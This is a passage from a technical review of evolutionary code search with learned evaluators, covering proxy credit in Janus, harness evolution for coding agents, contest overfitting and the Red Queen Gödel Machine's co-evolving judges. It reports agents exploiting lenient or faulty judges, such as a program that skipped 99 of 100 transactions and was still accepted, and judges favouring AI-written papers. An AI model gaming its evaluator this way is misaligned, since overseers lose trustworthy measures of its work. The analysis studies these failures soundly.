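Rank predictors for formulas also relied on order instead of exact scores. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) prove that a proxy whose score always rises with the real score has the same best design. To test how much average error matters in practice, they trained five kinds of proxy eight times each and measured their errors on high-scoring designs left out of the training data. On two tasks, the rank correlations between low error and the quality of the final design were 0.23 and −0.24. For a measure of how well the proxy picked out the best designs, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.52.

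Janus fits and scores its evaluators on the same archive, so they can overfit too. Janus therefore also uses later results. It groups similar candidates into regions and gives each evaluator a separate credit in each region:

credit = (1 − a) × F + a × g, where a = n/(n + κ).

Here n is the number of candidates in that region that the evaluator helped select for real tests. The term g reflects how often those candidates improved on the best so far, and by how much, and κ sets how quickly g outweighs F. With κ = 5, the credit of an evaluator with F = 0.9 and g = 0.1 falls to 0.5 after five tests and to 0.3 after fifteen. The evaluator could not have fitted these results, because it made its recommendations before they existed. The evaluators with the most credit in a region jointly score new candidates there.

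### Why every parent needs a real score

Janus uses the evaluators only to decide which candidates get a real test. A candidate can become a parent, or replace the best one so far, only after a real test shows it is valid. Until then, Janus keeps it in a separate pool and scores it again whenever the evaluators change.

Suppose a candidate has a feature that the evaluators overrate. If it could become a parent on its predicted score, its offspring would inherit the feature, and selection would favor those that exaggerated it. The population could evolve far in the wrong direction before a real test revealed the error, as happened in the search for brighter proteins. Under Janus's rule, the candidate uses one real test, its low score goes into the archive, and the evaluators that recommended it lose credit. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures*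 (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a proxy screens neural network designs but only trained and measured designs enter the archive.

Janus ranks candidates for real tests by predicted score, with added credit for uncertainty (including disagreement between evaluators) and for being unlike earlier candidates. It also regularly sends a new candidate straight to a real test without ranking it, in case all the evaluators underrate something good.

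### Results on five tasks

The main comparison was with a search that evolved candidates in the same way but had no proxy, so it ran a real test on every candidate. Both methods had the same number of real tests and ran three times on each task. The table shows how many real tests each needed to reach 99% of the final improvement achieved by the search without a proxy.

| Task | Ordinary search | Janus | Reduction |
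|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly without wearing it out | 82 | 32 | 61.0% |
| Managing queues in a network | 222 | 100 | 55.0% |
| Sending two colors of light to different outputs on a chip | 48 | 40 | 16.7% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80.0% |
| Restocking shops with perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 82.8% |

The average reduction of 59.1% counts each task equally, although Janus saved 12 tests on the reactor task and 122 on the network task. Across all five tasks, the total number of tests fell by 54.5%, from 396 to 180. Janus also ended with a better average result on every task.

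The "real" tests in these experiments were all detailed computer simulations. The battery simulation covered 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures, and a formula then estimated the battery's lifetime, so the score was partly a prediction. The experiments show that Janus needs fewer detailed simulations, but not that its designs work on physical batteries or reactors.

Saving real tests also required more computation by the language model. Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that the model processes) per real test. On the chip task, at the average rates for each method, it would have used about 750,000 extra tokens to save eight tests. That is worthwhile if each test takes ten hours, but probably not if it takes a minute. The quality of the language model also matters. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, Janus was behind the ordinary search for much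 of the run on the battery task, although it still finished ahead.

The researchers also tried a standard statistical model as the proxy, which predicts a program's score from its similarity to programs already tested. On four of the five tasks, the search did worse with this proxy than with none. Programs that look alike can behave very differently in a simulation.

They changed one part of Janus at a time on two tasks to see which parts mattered. The table shows the final percentage improvement over the starting program, with the variation between runs.

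| Version | Network queues | Light on a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.0 ± 0.1 | 655.7 ± 119.5 |
| No evolution of evaluators | 5.2 ± 0.7 | 429.9 ± 77.4 |
| One evaluator instead of several | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 340.7 ± 61.7 |
| Evaluators scored only by overall rank correlation | 5.8 ± 0.1 | 404.7 ± 6.7 |
| No credit from later results | 4.9 ± 0.1 | 382.5 ± 101.5 |

Every change made the result worse on both tasks. Scoring evaluators by their overall ranking did little harm on the network task but much more on the chip task, where using a single evaluator did the most harm. Every version still required a real test before a candidate could become a parent and kept the unranked tests, so the experiments don't measure the value of those two safeguards.

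### What the search never measures

Real tests correct an evaluator only for the kinds of candidate that get tested. Suppose an evaluator scores 100 candidates and the search tests the top ten, of which eight are good. Nine of the other 90 are also good, but the search never tests them. The archive now contains two candidates that the evaluator overrated and none that it underrated, so refitting the evaluator to this archive can correct overrating but provides no evidence of underrating.

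Janus keeps a varied archive that includes high scorers, recent candidates, borderline failures and unusual programs, but it can only choose from candidates that have had a real test. The same limit probably applies to its check on the evaluators. On 40 later candidates not used in fitting, evolved evaluators ranked the best ones much more accurately than the initial versions did. For the battery task, the measure N with k = 3 rose from 0.688 to 0.970. If the search mostly chose those candidates for their predicted scores, the result is weak evidence of how well the evaluators rank the ones it passed over.

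Testing some candidates at random reveals the missing errors. If the search also tests two of the 90 rejected candidates, chosen at random, each has a 1 in 45 chance of selection, so each result can represent 45 candidates. Over many repetitions, the estimated number of good candidates among the 90 averages nine, which is correct. The estimate is unbiased but very noisy. In any one round it is 0, 45 or 90, and it is 0 about 81% of the time.

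In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) derive weights of this kind for a search that chooses its measurements one after another. They prove that the weighted error is correct on average if every candidate still has some chance of selection at each step. If some candidates have no chance, the weights can't remove the resulting bias. A search meets this condition if it sometimes picks at random from the whole pool, but not if it always tests its top-ranked candidates.

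Weighting helps to measure an evaluator's accuracy, but it doesn't always help to fit a better evaluator. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) gives an example in which a biased sample does no harm when the model has the right form but worsens its predictions elsewhere when the form is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues found that their correction improved simple models such as straight-line fits but could be useless or even harmful for training neural networks. Fannjiang and Listgarten add that uneven weights reduce the effective amount of data. By a standard formula, if one of ten measurements has ten times the weight of each of the others, the ten are equivalent to only about 3.3 equally weighted ones. A search with a few dozen real results can't tolerate much of this loss.

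A search may also reasonably accept some bias, because it needs accurate rankings among the best candidates more than among the worst. But that bias could leave a whole family of good designs untested. Janus's unranked tests reduce this risk, although the language model still produces the tested candidates by altering programs that have already done well, so designs unlike any of its proposals never get a real test.

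## Coding agents and the judges that evolve with them

A coding agent is a language model working through a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools, memory and checks. The harness is a program, so a search can evolve it while the model stays the same. An agent reads records of earlier successes and failures on a set of tasks, rewrites part of the harness and runs the new version. If that agent runs on the same harness, it is in effect rewriting itself. The tasks usually come from a public benchmark, and several projects have reported final results on the same benchmark they used to select harnesses.

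### One benchmark for search and measurement

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran such a search on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. The search ran every task once with each of five harnesses and used the benchmark's own tests to pick the best. For comparison, they let the models try each task five times with the starting harness. The table gives averages over three models and two runs.

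| | One attempt per task | At least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 67.6% | 82.0% |
| Harness evolution | 69.7% | 79.0% |

The paper compares 82.0%, the score over five attempts before evolution, with 69.7%, the score on single attempts after it. This favors repeated attempts because the tests pick out a successful attempt for each task. Evolution raised the single-attempt score by about two points, from 67.6% to 69.7%, but lowered the five-attempt score by three, from 82.0% to 79.0%. Comparing 79.0% with 67.6% would mostly measure the benefit of trying five times.

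Wang and colleagues then used 45 tasks to evolve the harness, 10 to choose a version and 34 for the final measurement. On those 34, the average was 63.2% both before and after evolution. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed level and one lost 1.4, with each change equal to about one attempt out of 68. Wang and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to overfit. But even on tasks used in the search, the evolved harness gained only about two points per attempt, so there was little improvement that could fail to carry over to new tasks. The experiment shows more clearly that this search hardly improved the harness.

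When a harness does improve, the benefit seems to depend on how similar the new tasks are to the ones it evolved on. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a harness evolved for four rounds on three system-optimization tasks. The gain was largest on those three, carried over to other system-optimization tasks, and was unclear on unrelated ones.

Newer projects search on one set of tasks and measure results on another. *HarnessCompass* (2026) evolves a harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and reports results on the other 450. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixes five benchmarks in every batch and tests the resulting harness on five others. In *TransHarness* (2026), Xia, Wang and colleagues compare successful and failed attempts at the same task to write rules for when the harness should step in, then replay the rules on other tasks before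 keeping them. They used 300 recorded attempts from outside the target benchmarks and report gains on several of those benchmarks.

Fitting one task is harmless if that task is the only goal, as with packing 26 circles into a square. Wang and colleagues also let agents revise their harness while playing a single game from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the player has to discover. Over 25 games, with the same limit of 2,000 actions, the average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

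### Public and private scores

Programming contests with hidden tests offer a more direct check for overfitting. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 runs of four search systems. Ten of its 16 tasks come from AtCoder, a contest site that gives programs a public score and later judges them on private tests. For 30 combinations of system and problem, the researchers took the programs with the best public scores and rescored them on the private tests. They found that the private score had risen in 9 cases, fallen in 9 and stayed the same in 12.

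Some of the changes were large. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while one from another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610. On a different problem, OpenEvolve's program lost 1,995. There were too few runs to rank the systems, but the results show that a rising public score is poor evidence of a better program.

EvoTrace also shows that the most common kind of edit was changing numbers, such as a cooling rate or a threshold. About 30% of the lines added in a typical run repeated lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier, although this count includes comments and blank space. On the mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and tuned only their numbers, with 24 evaluations each. This matched or beat the final result of the whole run in 13 of 15 cases. Late progress in these searches is thus often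 numerical tuning, and the fixed numbers in FunSearch's packing rules tied those rules to their training items.

### A judge that changes only at checkpoints

Many tasks have no tests, public or private. No program can test whether a research paper is good, so a search for a better paper-writing agent needs a judge, usually another language model. A fixed judge has the same problem as a fixed test set, because the agents can learn what it scores highly. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore evolves the judge too.

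A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Later systems replaced the proof with benchmark scores. The name "Red Queen" comes from a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting just to keep up with rivals that are also evolving.

Each member of the archive is a workspace, a body of code containing a task agent, a judge and an agent that edits the whole workspace. The search runs in periods called epochs:

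1. Freeze one judge, which scores the task agents until the next checkpoint.
2. Edit workspaces to produce new task agents and new judges, and score the new judges on a fixed set of labeled examples, such as patches known to pass or fail their tests.
3. At the checkpoint, replace the frozen judge only if a challenger has a higher score on the labels.
4. After a replacement, erase every record that depended on the old judge.

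Freezing the judge keeps scores comparable. If each task agent were scored by the judge in its own workspace, an edit that made the judge more lenient would raise the agent's score without improving its work.

The fixed labels address a problem in CoCoEvo, where programs and tests could confirm each other's mistakes. A judge can take over only by agreeing with human decisions or objective results that the search can't change, not by approving of the current agents. This makes the method a form of predictive scoring.

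The comparison also allows for luck by scoring each judge at the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + right answers, 1 + wrong answers) distribution, a deliberately low estimate of its accuracy. A judge with 5 right answers out of 5 gets 0.61, which is lower than the 0.73 for a judge with 80 out of 100.

An invented example shows why the old records have to go. Agent A has been around since the time of a lenient judge, and agent B is new:

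| Agent | Accepted by the old judge | Accepted by the new judge | Rate with all records | Rate after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 2 of 10 | 78% | 20% |
| B | not judged | 6 of 10 | 60% | 60% |

Without erasure, the search would keep building on A. In a control run that kept the old scores, the rankings of agents before and after a judge was replaced had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new judge had little influence. Erasure removes only what the old judge affected, so the benchmark's test results and the judges' scores on the labels stay.

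Frequent replacement would waste a lot of work, so each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last. With checkpoints after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 evaluations, the search can lose at most 7,000 records in total, less than twice the 4,000 at the final checkpoint. The search rescores an old agent only when it returns to that agent, and it can reuse the agent's saved output.

### Turning a judge's approvals into tests

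A judge that is accurate on its labels can still judge the agents' own work badly. In the paper-writing experiments, the labels were accept-or-reject decisions on human-written papers. The most accurate reviewer from the comparison search agreed with 88 of 100 decisions that neither search had used, but it accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The labels included no AI-written papers, so this is a case of distribution shift.

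Iacob and colleagues respond by pooling the AI-written papers that replaced judges had accepted, and giving later judges credit for rejecting them. The pool has a quarter of the weight in choosing the next judge. A judge that rejected everything would be right about every paper in the pool, so the human papers are needed to keep judges from becoming too harsh.

The pool works like a set of adversarial tests, because a paper enters it by getting past a judge. Each time a judge is replaced, the pool is rebuilt using only the papers that judge had approved, so an older weakness can return unnoticed. Every paper in the pool is also presumed to deserve rejection, but no person graded them, and a good paper among them would be a test with a wrong expected answer.

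The reviewer selected with the pool was about equally strict with human and AI-written papers. On the 100 unused human papers, half of which people had accepted, it accepted 32 and agreed with 80 of the human decisions. An earlier reviewer from the same search had accepted 42 and agreed with 84. The extra strictness may therefore have led the later reviewer to reject more good human papers, though a difference of four decisions is small.

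### How many searches stand behind the results

The comparison method, HGM-H, explores the archive in the same way but never changes how it scores agents. For coding, it scores them using only the benchmark's tests, while the Red Queen version adds a code reviewer. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages, and DeepSWE has 113 larger tasks from 91 software projects.

| Measurement on tasks not used in the search | Red Queen | Comparison | Searches per method |
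|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 tasks | 82.1% (23 solved) | 75.0% (21 solved) | 1 |
| Polyglot, 166 tasks | 71.7% (119 solved) | 69.9% (116 solved) | 1 |
| Jump height from evolved reward functions | 0.365 m | 0.306 m | 5 |

The coding results differ by two and three tasks, and each method had only one search, so another pair of searches could easily reverse the order. Oved, Pony and colleagues ran three search systems 40 times each on five problems in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) and found that rankings changed with the number of runs. On a task about sending data between clouds, the system with the lowest average score per run also had the best result out of 40. The extra runs also exposed a faulty evaluator. In a task about ordering 100 database transactions, two of AdaEvolve's runs found programs that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99, and the evaluator accepted these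 programs as valid.

On DeepSWE, the advantage also depends on how much the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, reasons on each task. The search used the low reasoning setting.

| Coder | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Comparison search | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra with a standard harness | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |

At the high setting, the Red Queen coder solved one more task than the comparison coder, and both were close to the standard harness. The Red Queen search used 587 million tokens before it found its best coder, against 429 million for the comparison search. On Polyglot, it used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than the comparison search.

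It is doubtful that better judging produced the DeepSWE gain. Iacob and colleagues checked each judge's decisions against the test results of the patches it had reviewed during the search:

| Judges, in order of first use | Score on the labels | Passing patches accepted | Failing patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five after the original | 0.19 to 0.22 | 89 to 100% | 82 to 100% |
| Sixth | 0.36 | 92% | 92% |
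| Final | 0.48 | 35% | 21% |

The search had replaced its judge only three times when it created the winning coder, and the judges until then had accepted nearly everything, so they could hardly have guided the search. The winner's last edit let the coder add new regression tests, which check that old features still work, and the comparison search had found the same idea. Shared code may have helped more than the scores did, since 83% of the Red Queen search's accepted code changes either affected code used by both the coder and the judge or changed both roles. The final judge was better at separating good patches from bad ones, but it rejected most of the good ones.

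The jumping experiment has more runs, but its judge doesn't evolve. Agents wrote reward functions, which determine what a learning program rewards while it trains a controller for a simulated four-legged robot. The search scored the agents on walking tasks. In one version these tasks stayed the same, and in the other, obstacles appeared after 20 evaluations and wider ones after 50. Each search's best agent then wrote six reward functions for jumping, a task the search had never used.

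All five searches with obstacles led to jumping, compared with three of the five without. If the two versions were equally good, both failures would fall in the version without obstacles 22% of the time by chance. The difference in average height may also be misleading, because a reward function that fails to load counts as zero, and five such failures among the 30 written without obstacles would account for the whole difference. The obstacles appeared on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the agents could do, so the experiment tests changing the cases rather than co-evolving them.

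A separate experiment on mathematical proofs comes closer to isolating the effect of the replacement rule. It compared the full method with a version in which agents and graders could still evolve but the grader used for scoring stayed the same. On 548 proofs graded by people, the evolved graders agreed with the human grades 67.3% of the time under the full method and 65.7% under the other version. The uncertainty is about ten points either way, so the experiment shows no clear benefit from replacement.

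Using an evolved judge to score the final agents can also bias the result. In the main proof experiment, three graders gave the Red Queen agent an average of 4.33 out of 7 and a hand-built system 4.07. One of the three had evolved alongside the Red Queen agent. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 for the Red Queen agent and 4.08 for the hand-built system.

### Overfitting the labels

Every new judge is scored against the same labels, so the labels are also a fixed test set. The DeepSWE search had 114 labeled patches and produced 82 workspaces, each containing a judge. Suppose all 82 judges had a true accuracy of 70%, with independent errors. The standard error on 114 patches would be 4.3 points, and the best of the 82 scores would be about 2.4 standard errors above the true accuracy, at roughly 80%.

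The low estimate used for comparing judges offers only limited protection. It has about a 5% chance of exceeding the true accuracy of any one judge. Among 82 independent judges, the chance that at least one estimate is too high is 1 − 0.95^82, or 98.5%, and the rule picks the judge with the highest estimate. Iacob and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the 5% still holds after selection, but repeated selection undermines that assumption.

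The bound used earlier for test cases also applies to labels. If one of 82 judges chosen in advance got all 114 patches right, its true error rate would be at most (ln 82 + ln 20)/114, or 6.5%, with 95% confidence. Real judges make mistakes, so the calculation needs a related result, Hoeffding's inequality. With N judges, n labels and a risk δ of being wrong, no judge's score exceeds its true accuracy by more than

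√((ln N + ln 1/δ) / 2n).

The table gives this margin in percentage points for δ = 5%.

| Judges the bound has to cover | 114 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| One, chosen in advance | 11 | 4 |
| 82, chosen in advance | 18 | 6 |
| 82 in each of 2^81 possible searches | 53 | 18 |

The last row is there because the judges were not chosen in advance. Scores on the labels help determine which workspace the search edits next. If those scores settled only one two-way choice at each of the 81 edits, there would be 2^81 possible searches. A margin of 53 points is too wide to guarantee anything useful. The 114 patches also come in pairs from 57 tasks, so they carry less information than 114 independent patches would.

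The design makes this worst case less likely, because the editing agent never sees results on these labels and so can't write a judge that looks up the answers. In the signal-filtering experiment described at the start, hiding the test cases prevented most of the overfitting.

The sixth DeepSWE judge may still be an example of overfitting. It scored 0.36 on the labels, well above the 0.22 of earlier judges, yet it accepted passing and failing patches at the same rate. The sample included only 25 failing patches, and distribution shift could also explain the result. The labeled patches came from three other models, and the failing ones were near misses that passed 91% of their tests on average, so patches from the evolving coder may have had different faults. The project set aside 56 more labeled patches for a final check. If a judge did well on the original 114 labeled patches but badly on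 these 56, it would have overfitted. If it did well on both sets but badly during the search, that would suggest distribution shift.

Adding more labels or replacing some between epochs would help reduce overfitting. To detect distribution shift, people would have to label some of the evolving agents' own output. This labeling takes time and is hard when people disagree about the answer.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, do without human labels for that reason. They evolve a rubric for judging emotional-support conversations, and score it by the product of four numbers between 0 and 1:

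discrimination between models × reliability × performance on unseen scenarios × lack of overlap between criteria.

The four numbers are multiplied, so a rubric that gets a zero on any of them scores zero overall. The rubric has no labels to overfit, but none of the numbers measures whether it agrees with a more trusted judgment. A criterion that favored long replies could separate models consistently, hold up on new conversations and overlap with nothing else in the rubric, even if long replies gave people no more support.
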